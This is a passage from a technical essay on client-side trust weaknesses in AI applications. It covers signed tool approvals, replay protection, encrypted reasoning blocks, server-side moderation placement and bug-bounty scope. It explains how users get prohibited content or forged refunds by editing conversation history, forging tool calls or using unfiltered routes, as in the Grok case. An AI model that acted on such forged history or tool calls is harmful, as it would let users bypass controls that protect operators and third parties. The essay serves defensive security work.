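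In the earlier example of two filters, altered clients sent a tenth of all prohibited requests, and 2.9% of the total got through. If attestation kept out nine in ten of those clients and their users gave up, that share would fall to 1.1%. Copying the client's filter to the server would lower it to 1% without attestation, again assuming that the filters err independently. A developer who wants better moderation should therefore copy the filter to the server first. Attestation is more useful against automated bulk use, because an attacker then needs real devices or has to automate the real app.

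People have objected to attestation over privacy and open access. It gives Apple or Google a role in deciding whether someone can use an unrelated service, and the company may learn that a device asked for a check. Apple reduces the risk of tracking by using a separate key for each installation of an app, so two developers can't recognise the same phone by comparing keys.

The objection about access seems harder to answer. People who use GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, can fail Play Integrity's stricter checks because Google hasn't certified their system, even though their phones may be safer than old certified ones. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar system for web browsers. Mozilla and other critics argued that it would let websites shut out browsers they didn't approve of, and Google dropped the proposal that year. A developer can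 limit the damage by responding to a failed check with lower usage limits or closer review instead of refusing service.

### Did the server issue this data?

A message authentication code (MAC) lets a server hand data to a client and recognise it when it comes back. Suppose a customer of the online shop wants £20 back for a chipped teapot, and an employee approves. The shop's server puts the details together and computes

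tag = HMAC(*key*, encode(*version, user, session, tool, arguments, expiry, one-time number*))

HMAC is a standard method that combines a secret key with data to produce a short tag, typically 32 bytes long. The function "encode" turns the seven fields into one string of bytes. The server sends the fields and the tag to the customer's page and keeps the key. When the page requests the refund, it sends both back. The server recomputes the tag from the fields it received and runs the refund only if the two tags match.

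If the customer changes £20 to £2,000, the server computes the tag for £2,000, finds that it doesn't match the tag in the request, and refuses the request. The customer can't calculate the right tag without the key, and the chance of guessing a 32-byte tag is 1 in 2^256.

The other fields prevent subtler changes.

| Field | What could go wrong if the tag didn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Version | The server reads an old approval under new rules and misunderstands a field |
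| User | One customer uses another's approval |
| Session | A customer moves an approval into a different conversation |
| Tool | An approval for a £20 voucher pays out £20 in cash |
| Arguments | A customer raises the amount or changes the order |
| Expiry | A customer saves the approval and uses it next year |
| One-time number | The server can't distinguish a replay from a second, genuine approval of the same refund |

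A MAC doesn't hide anything, so the customer can read every field, including any note the employee added. AI SDK's documentation similarly warns that a tool can remove a field from the model's input before anyone sees the approval request, but the messages sent to the page still contain the original input.

Vercel's optional signature for tool approvals in this toolkit is a MAC of this kind, but it covers fewer fields. It includes the tool's name, the tool call's identifier and the arguments. The documentation doesn't list a user, session or expiry among the signed fields, so a developer who needs those limits has to enforce them separately.

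The signature also covers the approval request that the server issued, but not the person's answer, which the client adds later. A valid signature proves that the server requested approval for a £20 refund, but whoever controls the page can still answer "yes". In the shop, the server should issue the approval only after the employee has logged in and clicked the button.

The person must also see the value the tool will use. Some tools convert their input before they run, for example from "£20" to 2,000 pence. When an approval comes back, the AI SDK repeats the conversion from the original input and checks the result against what the person approved.

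### Why the encoding must be unambiguous

A MAC protects the bytes that go into it. If two different sets of fields produce the same bytes, they produce the same tag, and the server can't tell them apart. The encoding therefore has to be injective, meaning that encode(*x*) = encode(*y*) only if *x* = *y*.

Joining fields with a separator doesn't guarantee that different fields produce different strings. If a server puts a slash between fields, "gift" and "card/20" become "gift/card/20", and so do "gift/card" and "20". An authentication tag computed on that string for one pair is therefore valid for the other.

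In July 2026, Vercel fixed a flaw in how its AI SDK signed approvals. According to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*, the SDK had joined the signed fields with line breaks, but a tool's name or a call's identifier could also contain a line break. A signed approval could therefore pass the check for a different set of fields. The cryptography was sound and an attacker didn't need the secret key, but they did need a genuine approval that could be read a second way to their advantage, so the practical risk was probably small for most applications.

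The toolkit now uses JSON, a standard text format that marks where each field begins and ends, and adds a prefix with the format version. The old format was ambiguous only when a field contained a line break, so the toolkit still accepts signatures in that format if no field contains one. Approvals that were waiting during the upgrade therefore kept working.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of letting the same approval produce different bytes. If one server writes an amount as 20 and another as 20.0, a genuine refund fails. This is safer than ambiguity, but a developer tired of complaints may be tempted to switch the check off.

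### Is it fresh?

The customer could send the £20 approval twice, unchanged. Both copies would have the right tag, because an unchanged message produces the same MAC tag under the same key. The expiry stops the second copy only if it arrives after the expiry time. To stop it sooner, the server must record the one-time number when it accepts the approval and refuse any later request that uses the same number.

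The record can be small because the server can delete a number once its approval has expired. A company that issued ten approvals a second, each valid for 15 minutes, would never need to store more than 9,000 numbers. But all of its servers must share the record, or a customer could use the same approval once on each of them.

The server also has to check and record the number in a single step. If it records the number only after paying, it can accept two copies of a request that arrive together, because the number is still unused when it checks each one. The server should therefore reserve the number before it contacts the payment company.

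A repeated request can be legitimate. If the server pays the £20 refund but the reply gets lost, the customer's page may send the request again. An error message would then suggest that the refund had failed. It is better for the server to save the result with the one-time number and return that result for every further copy of the request, without paying again.

In the AI SDK, the tool call's identifier could serve as the one-time number, but the signature doesn't record whether the server has already run the call. The refund tool could record that itself.

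### Changing the key and rechecking permission

Anyone who holds the MAC key can approve refunds, so the key must never be in the client. Vercel recommends using a random secret of at least 32 bytes and making it available to every server that handles requests, because one server may sign an approval and another may check it on the next turn.

Companies change these signing keys from time to time to limit the damage from a leak nobody has noticed. If a company swaps the key all at once, every waiting approval fails. Vercel's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists a key change among the common causes of the error, along with forged approvals and altered arguments. To avoid this, servers usually sign with the new key but accept tags made with the old one for a while. This overlap only needs to last as long as the longest approval. After a known leak, servers should reject the old tags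 immediately, even though some honest customers will have to ask again.

A valid tag shows that the shop approved the refund earlier. Since then, the customer's bank may have returned the money, or the shop may have blocked the account for fraud, so the server must apply its current rules when the refund runs. In the AI SDK, a refusal under the server's current policy overrides a valid signature.

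### Signed data or a record on the server

A shop could avoid most of this by keeping the approval in its own database and sending the page only an identifier. Similarly, Microsoft has proposed either storing conversation history on the server or having the client keep a signed history.

| | Signed data held by the client | Record held by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The key, and any one-time numbers in use | Every conversation or approval |
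| Privacy | The operator need not keep a copy between requests | The operator must protect the copies and delete them on time |
| Revocation | Needs a short expiry or a list of cancelled items | Change or delete the record |
| Old copies | Valid unless the server tracks the latest version | No effect, because the server uses its own record |
| Main risk | Anyone who gets the key can forge data | Anyone who breaks into the database can change it |

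For the refund, the record on the server seems clearly better. The shop has to record the one-time number anyway, so signing saves hardly any storage, and the shop can easily cancel an approval stored in its database.

The choice is less clear for conversation history, because it is longer and more private. But signing it takes more care than signing a refund. If the server signs each answer separately, a customer can rearrange genuine answers. For example, if the model truthfully answers a question about a toaster with "Yes, that one is 30% off", the customer could move that answer to follow a question about a kettle, and its tag would still be valid. The tag has to cover both the answer and everything that came before it.

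Even then, a customer could send back an older version of the whole history, such as one from before they used a discount that the shop offers once per conversation. The server can prevent this by storing the number of the latest turn. That takes little space, but it stops users from going back to an earlier message and trying a different question, which is a useful feature of many chat apps.

OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a stored chain of responses, as it would if the developer sent it again, so storing a conversation with the provider doesn't necessarily make it cheaper.

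### Reasoning that clients must return unchanged

Large providers already send clients protected data and expect it back. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they need it again on later turns, especially when they use tools. Providers don't want customers to read or alter the raw reasoning. If the provider doesn't store the conversation, the client has to keep the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back.

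For Claude models, this data comes in thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block has a signature field that contains the full reasoning, encrypted, and the API uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block. The developer can see at most a summary of the reasoning. If the summary is turned off, the API ignores any text that the client puts in its place.

In 2026, Anthropic's API also began to check whether each of these blocks comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, according to the company's support article *Preserved thinking*. If any of these differ, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. The rule applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

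Anthropic says its purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Encryption kept the customer from directly reading the reasoning inside a block, but the model could still read it, so a user who altered earlier messages could get the model to output it.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, blocks from some models also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The API drops blocks from any other account without returning an error, so someone who finds a leaked conversation can't use an unlinked account to extract the reasoning. This restriction resembles the "user" field in the refund tag.

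None of this authenticates Claude's visible answers, because the check covers what came before a thinking block and the answer comes after it. If the customer in the kettle example edits the latest answer, the context before the last thinking block is unchanged, so the check doesn't detect the edit. Clients may also leave out earlier thinking blocks when no tool is in use, and the server has nothing to check in a history without any blocks.

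The check makes editing conversations harder for honest developers. A developer who deletes a customer's home address from an old message must also remove every later thinking block, and Claude then continues without that reasoning. Developers whose own programs shorten long conversations have to change those programs or use Anthropic's tool for shortening them.

Google's Gemini models return encrypted reasoning as thought signatures. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send them back exactly as received, but the API enforces this only for tool calls in the current turn, so a missing signature on ordinary text causes no error. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google also documents a way to skip the check for calls its model didn't make, such as those in a conversation moved from another company's model, but strongly discourages using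 it.

Google's check is therefore poor evidence that the model made a particular tool call, and Google doesn't present it as such. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, the rule is stricter in Gemini 3 to improve performance with tools. A developer who wants to stop forged refunds still needs their own record or MAC. Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, a developer guide in Korean, describes a newer interface that stores the conversation and its signatures on Google's servers by default, though developers can have the client return them instead.

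OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning to developers who don't let it store their responses, including organisations with a zero data retention agreement. When a long conversation has to be shortened, it also returns an encrypted item, which it describes as opaque, to carry the important earlier information into the next request. Both methods keep the privacy advantage of having the client hold the data, without letting the client read or edit it.

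Encrypted items can also cause errors when requests pass through a gateway. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe a failure in LiteLLM, a gateway that spreads requests over several accounts or regions. When a follow-up request containing OpenAI's encrypted reasoning was sent with a different API key, the service couldn't process the encrypted content and returned an error. A gateway has to send such a request back to where the reasoning came from.

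OpenAI doesn't apply this protection to ordinary answers either. Its *Create a conversation* describes messages with the assistant label as "presumed" to come from the model. For the shop, the reliability of that presumption depends on the server that assembled the messages.

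## Where should moderation run instead?

Moderation should run on computers that the user doesn't control, at every point where prohibited material could enter or leave the service. Valid credentials and signatures can't replace it, because a paying customer with a genuine app and an unaltered history can still ask for a prohibited picture.

Complete mediation, a rule security engineers have had since 1975, requires a system to check every attempt to use something it protects, including during recovery and maintenance. If the system saves time by remembering that it allowed something earlier, it must update that memory when circumstances change. Drupal's moderation filter relies on earlier checks when it reads only the newest message, and this fails once the client can supply the older messages.

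Complete mediation was originally a rule about permissions, where each check has a right answer because a file's list of authorised users either includes someone or doesn't. A content filter can misjudge content, so complete mediation guarantees only that the filter runs on everything. Moving checks to the server removes one weakness but does not make the filters accurate. In 2026, researchers still obtained prohibited images from major hosted models through the wording of their prompts alone.

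### Four places to check

In the greeting-card app, the input check should run immediately before the model, after the developer's server has added its instructions, the earlier turns and any attached document. The output check should run before the answer leaves the server, and each tool needs its own check when it runs. Somebody also has to monitor the account over time, because fifty rewordings of an odd request suggest an attempt to get past the checks, even though a single odd request may be harmless.

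| Where the check runs | What it can catch | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input to the model | A prohibited request, even one split between an old turn and a new one | A harmless-looking request that leads to a prohibited answer |
| Output, before release | A prohibited answer, whatever the request looked like | Anything a tool has already done |
| Tool, when it runs | A prohibited description or action, however the call arrived | Text the model writes without using a tool |
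| Account, over time | Repeated attempts and bulk misuse | The first offence, and misuse spread over many accounts |

The provider and the developer both need to monitor accounts because each sees only part of the activity. OpenAI has the final input but may see only one customer, the developer, sending thousands of requests. The developer can tell from the logins, for example, that one person sent 40 of the day's 50 blocked requests.

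"Complete input" is also hard to achieve. When developers ask OpenAI to score a conversation that involves tools, the scoring covers the arguments and results of tool calls but not the tools' names, descriptions and required formats. That is reasonable if the developer wrote them, but if the server accepts a tool's description from the client, the model reads text that this check didn't cover.

### Azure's layers

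Azure OpenAI, the service in the Storm-2139 case, combines immediate filtering with slower monitoring. According to Microsoft, classifiers evaluate each prompt and answer in real time, and the service filters them against thresholds the customer has configured. This happens before the customer receives anything, except in the asynchronous streaming mode. For DALL·E images, prompt transformation was a further step.

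Microsoft's abuse monitoring checks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the rules. If its algorithms find signs of this, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and Microsoft employees review it where necessary. The employees need a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and they can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Microsoft says they then confirm or correct the system's classification. If the abuse is serious or keeps happening, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the account.

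This monitoring usually comes too late to stop the image that triggers it, but it can limit further attempts, which a filter that checks one request at a time can't do. Because it acts on the customer's account, a single abusive end user of a careless app could cause trouble for all the app's other users.

Some customers don't want Microsoft's staff to read their prompts. Larger customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which turns off both human review and the storage of prompts for it. Automated review of prompts and answers may continue as they pass through. If it finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. The real-time filter is a separate control, so this exemption doesn't turn it off.

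When customers train their own version of a model, Microsoft also tests it for harmful responses and records only whether they may deploy it. A filter tuned to the old model's mistakes may be a poor match for the new one's, which is also why complete mediation covers maintenance.

### Who decides how strict the filter is?

The provider can set a minimum level of moderation for everyone, and developers can make moderation stricter or, with permission, looser. The end user shouldn't be able to weaken a control that protects other people. Azure stores the thresholds in the customer's configuration, so requests don't have to include them.

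OpenAI leaves more to the developer in a feature that returns moderation scores with a text answer. The developer asks for both in one request. The model answers as usual, and OpenAI attaches separate results for the input and the output. Each result shows whether anything was flagged, in which categories, and with what confidence between 0 and 1. The scores don't block anything by themselves. OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the answer or acting on it.

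The review has to happen on the developer's server, because leaving it to the web page would make enforcement client-side, no matter how good OpenAI's classifier is.

OpenAI advises against automatically blocking everything that is flagged, because a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing. The company also plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, so a developer who blocks everything above 0.7 may find that the same threshold blocks different content after an upgrade.

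A score of 0 can also be misleading, because some categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If an app submits a hateful cartoon without any text, the hate score is 0 because the model didn't check the image for hate. The results list which types of input each score covers, so a program can detect these cases. The moderation model can't classify audio, so a voice app would have to submit a transcript.

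A gateway can prevent the client from choosing how strict moderation is. The guide *OpenAI moderation* describes how the gateway program agentgateway adds the operator's moderation setting to each request it sends to OpenAI, replacing any setting the client sent.

The gateway has two documented gaps. If the operator hasn't configured the setting, the gateway passes the client's value through unchanged. Some routes also forward requests exactly as they arrive, without adding the setting. A safer rule would be to delete any security setting from the client for which the server has no value, and to do so on every route.

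### Keeping prompts and rules on the server

A developer's instructions to the model are also rules. Firebase AI Logic, a Google service, lets a phone app or web page use Gemini without the developer running a server. An app built this way can contain the full instructions and send them with each request. If the greeting-card app did so, a user could delete the sentence telling the model to draw only greeting cards.

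Firebase's *Secure your prompts and iterate faster with server prompt templates* (2025) introduces templates that store the prompt on Google's servers. Each template also fixes the model, its settings and the format of its answer. The app sends only the template's identifier and the values that fill its blanks, such as "birthday" and "otter". Firebase assembles the full prompt and sends it to Gemini. In April 2026, Firebase (2026) extended the templates to chat and to function calling, Google's term for tool calls.

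Even if the official app uses a template, an altered client could send a complete prompt instead, because Firebase still lets developers send complete prompts from the client. Firebase's *Enforce template-only mode* describes a separate setting that makes the service reject every request that doesn't use a template. The setting applies to all the apps in a project, which is good for security but presumably breaks old copies of an app that still send their own prompts, so a developer has to wait for people to update or block their requests.

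Even then, the user controls what goes into the blanks and could type a paragraph of new instructions in one meant for an animal. Firebase recommends strong validation of these values. The card app could accept only animals from a list, which would leave very little room for misuse but would also reject any animal not on the list. A general chatbot can't do this because its main blank holds whatever the user wants to say. For such an app, the template protects the system instructions and the choice of model, but the content filter still has to check the message.

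Templates also make fixes faster, because a developer can tighten a rule on the server without releasing a new version of the app and relying on users to install it. A bad edit spreads just as fast. Firebase suggests locking templates that are in use, but the lock mainly prevents accidents, since a team member with the right permissions can remove it.

### Checks that don't run

A server-side filter gives no protection if it is configured but never runs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, a vulnerability record from June 2026, describes such a failure in the LiteLLM gateway. Administrators believed that their blocklist and content-safety checks were active, but the gateway did not validate the input. An attacker needed only a low level of access to exploit the flaw.

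OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) is narrower, naming only the check for banned keywords, and lists versions up to 1.82.5 as affected. The flaw may therefore have left LiteLLM's other filters working. As of the record's last update on 8 July, OSV listed no repaired version and reported that a working exploit was public. Red Hat gives the flaw a low preliminary severity score, 4.3 out of 10, reasoning that it doesn't let anyone run code or steal data. OSV scores it 2.1 on a newer version of the scale. A company that relied on the keyword list to filter a children's app would probably rate the flaw as more severe.

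The agentgateway developers found a similar problem in OpenAI's scoring feature, which has a mode called "block". When they tested that mode on four models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, requests with flagged input received scores but still got complete answers. To block such requests, agentgateway offers a separate guard that sends the prompt to OpenAI's moderation service first and refuses flagged requests itself. The guard also has an audit mode, which records problems but lets the traffic through. This is useful for trying out a new rule, but audit mode has to be turned off for the guard to block requests.

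Honest users complain within minutes when a filter wrongly refuses everything, but they won't report one that lets everything through, because the service seems to work well. Operators can detect this failure by regularly sending a harmless test phrase that the filter should block, through the same route customers use, and raising an alarm if an answer comes back. The server can also record which checks ran for each answer, which would help find faults that affect only some requests.

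### Grok's image limits in January 2026

Users can bypass a filter that works perfectly on one route by taking another. This seems to have happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late 2025, Musk's social network X built Grok's image editor into its site and app. Users soon made sexualised pictures of real people, including some children, without their consent.

X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the limit applied on X, but the standalone Grok app still made pictures for anyone. TechSpot (2026) reports that even on X, the limit stopped free users who asked Grok in a public reply but left the same editor available to them elsewhere on the site and in the app.

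On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, with further blocks in places where such pictures are illegal. The announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website (Matthews, 2026). Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, said that the website still produced nudity that Grok on X would not. AI Forensics reported the same difference after examining 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Euronews tried a prompt the next day and got a refusal, but one refusal doesn't show that other attempts would fail.

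Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more systematic test, in which Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), often after the reporters had said that the person didn't consent. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), but with so few prompts, that drop could be chance. Grok's public account on X, meanwhile, was no longer producing nearly as many such images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so other companies' systems could evidently recognise them.

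None of these tests involved an altered client, and outsiders can't see where X's checks ran. The difference may also have been policy rather than an engineering mistake, if X chose looser rules for its standalone products. But if X meant to stop such pictures everywhere, a check at the image tool would have covered the public replies, the app and the website. The rules could still vary by country, because the server can pass the user's location to the check.

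Grok still made fake nude images in new research that Hutchinson (2026) reported in June, in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the rocket company through which Musk now runs his AI business (Claims Journal, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*). Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive pictures after the restriction to subscribers (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). X's safety team says that users deliberately got around its safeguards and that the company has since tightened them. No court has yet decided who is right. Whatever the outcome, requiring a subscription doesn't restrict which pictures the tool will make.

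### When the filter is unavailable

Filters sometimes crash or take too long. A service fails open if it then continues without the filter, and fails closed if it refuses the request. OpenAI's scoring feature leaves this choice to the developer. If the moderation step can't finish, the result may contain an error in place of the scores. Most of OpenAI's sample programs stop at that point, so they fail closed. A program that checks only for a flag, and treats content without one as safe, fails open even if the developer never intended it.

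Failing open appears to do little harm when outages are accidental. If a filter catches a share *s* of prohibited requests while it is running, and is available for a share *a* of the time, a service that fails open lets through a share 1 − *as* of them. With a filter that catches 80% and is available 99.9% of the time, that is 20.08%, compared with 20% for a filter that never fails. Failing closed would avoid the extra 0.08 percentage points, but it would also turn away everyone who tried to use the service during the outages, which total about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

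This calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to what people send. If a user can cause the failure, *a* may be close to zero for the requests that matter. For example, OpenAI's moderation service accepts images of up to 20 megabytes, so a user could make the check fail by sending a larger one. An app that accepts larger images should either reject them or shrink them before the check and give the image model the same smaller copy. It should never skip the check because a file is too big. A sudden rise in filter errors from one account is also worth investigating.

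A service can fail open in some parts and fail closed in others. During an outage, the greeting-card app might keep answering questions about delivery times, using a simple word list instead of the usual classifier, but stop making pictures until the classifier returns. A tool that pays refunds should also wait, because nobody can filter a payment after it has gone out. Failing closed is the better default for anything the provider would not supply to any user, while failing open is easier to defend for filters that mainly enforce politeness.

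### What server-side checks cost

A separate moderation check adds a round trip to every request. If the check takes 0.2 seconds and the model then takes 3 seconds, the user waits 3.2 seconds. The server can avoid the extra delay by starting both at the same time and holding the answer until the check finishes. The user then waits 3 seconds, but the developer also pays for answers that the check blocks. This only works if the model does nothing but write text. If it can also call tools, it may, for example, issue a refund before the check has finished.

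A classifier can be cheap to run, as Anthropic's newer system is, and OpenAI doesn't charge for its moderation service. But an output check costs more than the price of the classifier, because the main model has already spent time generating every answer the check blocks.

Account monitoring reduces privacy because it requires some record of what people did. A Microsoft moderator answering De Ieso's (2025) forum question in *Azure OpenAI* said that the service kept prompts and answers for 30 days for abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft's later documentation, automated review doesn't store them, and the stored copies are for human reviewers. A small developer could keep less, such as a daily count of each user's blocked requests. That would be enough to spot someone making fifty attempts, but if the user complained that the filter was wrong, the developer would have no prompt to review.

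The biggest drawback of moderation may be wrongly blocked requests, because prohibited requests are usually rare. Suppose the card app receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited. A filter that catches 80% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 80 prohibited requests and 999 honest ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would stop about 50 honest ones. If a request must instead pass four checks that each wrongly block 1%, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 3.9% of honest requests, or over 3,900 a day. A developer who adds checks at every point therefore needs each one to have a lower false-alarm rate than a single filter would need.

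Blocking a request sometimes does more harm than answering it. In agentgateway's example, a person writes that they want to hurt themselves. The guard that blocks flagged requests returns one line saying that the moderation policy has blocked the content. If the server only scores the message, the model replies that it is sorry they feel this way and continues its response. The classifier was right to flag the message in both cases, but a server that could only block would have cut off someone who needed an answer.

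## Is a client-trust weakness a security flaw, and who must fix it?

A client-trust weakness is a security flaw if the server relies on the client for a control that protects the provider or other people, even if the user who exploits it has also broken the rules. Companies don't always see it that way. When a user obtains a prohibited picture, the provider can treat it as a breach of its terms of use and leave it to an abuse team, which may suspend the account. A security engineer would look instead at the control that failed. MITRE calls it a "fundamental design flaw" to protect a server with checks that exist only in the client, whatever the user gains by getting around them.

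Whether a client-trust weakness is classified as a security flaw affects who reads a report of it, whether the finder gets paid and whether anyone changes the server. Suspending one account leaves the weakness in place for the next user.

### Three cases

When a chatbot's page deletes a finished answer because the moderation verdict came late, as some well-known chatbots have done, the user has already read it. The user may not have altered the page or its requests, so an abuse team has little to act on beyond the original question. The control failed only if the provider wanted to keep the text from everyone. Even then, the harm may be trivial. Google (2023) offered no reward for getting an AI product to answer a harmful question when the answer was already available online.

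The altered conversation is harder to classify because the same edit can be legitimate. A developer who writes an assistant turn by hand is using a documented feature. But if a customer can do it through the shop's web page, the shop's server is letting the customer write the model's turns. That is a flaw in the shop's software whether the result is a false discount on a kettle or instructions for making a drug, though an abuse team would probably notice only the instructions.

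The unauthorised refund involves no prohibited content. The customer may have committed fraud, and the shop can close the account, but the server would still refund the next person who sent a fabricated tool call. AWS, Google and Vercel all treated flaws that let tools run without proper authorisation as security vulnerabilities.

A practical test is whether changing the server would fix the problem without improving how the model or its filters judge content. All three cases pass because the server could, respectively, hold back the answer, keep its own copy of the conversation, or match the refund to a recorded decision. An ordinary jailbreak fails because the server worked as designed and the model or filter misjudged the wording. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2023, when it excluded model safety issues from its rewards because they "are not individual, discrete bugs", as quoted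 by TechTarget. That reason doesn't apply to most client-trust weaknesses, because they have a specific fix.

### What the bug-bounty rules cover

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The current bounty rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google mostly separate prohibited content from security. OpenAI (2026) announced a new safety bounty on 25 March, Anthropic's policy on the bounty platform HackerOne is dated 7 May 2026, and Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* on 7 April 2026. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) introduced Google's dedicated AI programme on 6 October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope.

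| Company | Jailbreaks and prohibited content | Flaws closest to tampering with requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public safety bounty, with private programmes for some serious harms | Access beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty; evading a ban or anti-automation controls goes to the safety bounty |
| Anthropic | Outside the main bounty; reports go to a separate email address | Flaws in infrastructure and code go to the main bounty |
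| Google | Outside the AI bounty; reports go through the feedback button in the product | Unauthorised use of features on Google's servers goes to the AI bounty |
| Microsoft | Outside the Copilot bounty; reports go to the security portal as "AI derived harm" | The Copilot bounty pays up to $20,000 for access-control flaws and $8,000 for poor input validation |

OpenAI excludes general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". It may still reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many client-trust weaknesses fit this description. OpenAI's safety and security teams can also pass reports to each other, so picking the wrong programme may not matter much to a researcher.

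Microsoft's rules are less favourable to someone who edits only their own conversation. They exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on "users other than the attacker". They also exclude cookie replay, the reuse of a saved login cookie, so someone who reports a real replay weakness may earn nothing. Microsoft's severity guide grades security flaws but marks content issues only as in or out of scope, based partly on whether the information is available elsewhere.

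Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the feedback button records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need when they retrain a model. Reporting a jailbreak this way makes sense. But retraining won't repair a server that accepts forged answers, and a report sent through the button might never reach the engineers who run the server.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Microsoft's Copilot rules explicitly mention edited conversation history, so how a researcher describes it probably matters a lot. A report looks like a jailbreak if it opens with prohibited instructions, and like an input-validation flaw if it uses a harmless example to show that the server accepted an answer the model never gave.

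The exclusion of jailbreaks has also become less strict. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward in its private programme for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity help from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's draft scale rates the severity of these jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, even if it exposes a badly designed server.

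Smaller companies often have no rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. Policies that covered AI accepted flaws described in conventional security terms about 90% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

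### Who should make the repair?

The company that can distinguish genuine data from forged data should check it. The shop knows whether it took an assistant message from its own database or from a customer's browser, but OpenAI can't tell, because both arrive with the shop's credentials. The framework's developer doesn't know where each shop gets its messages, but does choose how the software handles them by default.

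| Who | What they should do | What they usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Filter the complete input and output, and offer stored or signed conversations | Whether the developer or an end user wrote an earlier message |
| Framework author | Make the safe behaviour the default and document what the framework trusts | Where each application gets its messages |
| Application developer | Label users' messages on the server and check permissions before tools run | What the provider's filters miss |
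| Gateway operator | Apply the same rules on every route and test that the checks run | Whether a particular refund is due |

One company can have several of these roles. A company that runs its own gateway has to do both jobs, and a provider that also offers a managed agent service takes on some of the framework author's work.

AWS secures the infrastructure for its managed agent service but calls caller authorisation and input validation "a customer responsibility". A shop that lets shoppers and employees use the same agent must therefore make sure that shoppers can't use the employees' refund tool.

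The open-source toolkit Strands Agents leaves even more to the developer. According to its documentation, an agent "treats its message history as trusted input". Developers can load history that their own application produced or kept in storage that only that application can write to, but they should treat anything from a request as untrusted. If they must accept history that a caller can influence, they should remove pending tool calls from the end, though this leaves any forged tool results in place.

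According to trackr.live, as of early August 2026 there was no separate vulnerability record for the Python version of Strands running a pending tool call without a model turn. trackr.live argues that this is a vulnerability only when an application passes a caller's messages to the agent unfiltered. AWS did publish a vulnerability record for similar behaviour in its managed service. Treating the two cases differently is defensible because AWS itself received callers' messages in that service, whereas the developer receives them in an application built on Strands.

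Pydantic AI, Google's Agent Development Kit and Vercel's AI SDK do more by default. Since their fixes in 2026, all three check at least part of the history before running a tool, although Vercel's signatures remain optional. These checks concern tool calls, so they wouldn't reveal edits to an ordinary answer, such as one about a kettle.

Strands is right that its toolkit can't determine which messages a developer trusts, but a safer default would still help. Cleaning a history is easy to get wrong because removing one message can expose another pending call beneath it, as the flaw in Pydantic AI showed. Under the Strands approach, every developer who accepts outside history must do this correctly on their own. The toolkit could instead refuse to run a pending call unless the developer had marked the history as trusted. This would break some applications that resume work legitimately, but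 their developers could fix them by adding the mark.

### The position of good-faith researchers

A researcher who tests a client-trust weakness must send requests that the official client wouldn't send, which may break a service's terms. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

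Whether a weakness is classed as a security flaw therefore matters to researchers too. Someone who shows that a server pays forged refunds is recognisably doing security research, but someone who shows that an edited conversation produces hateful text may have less protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. They proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules.

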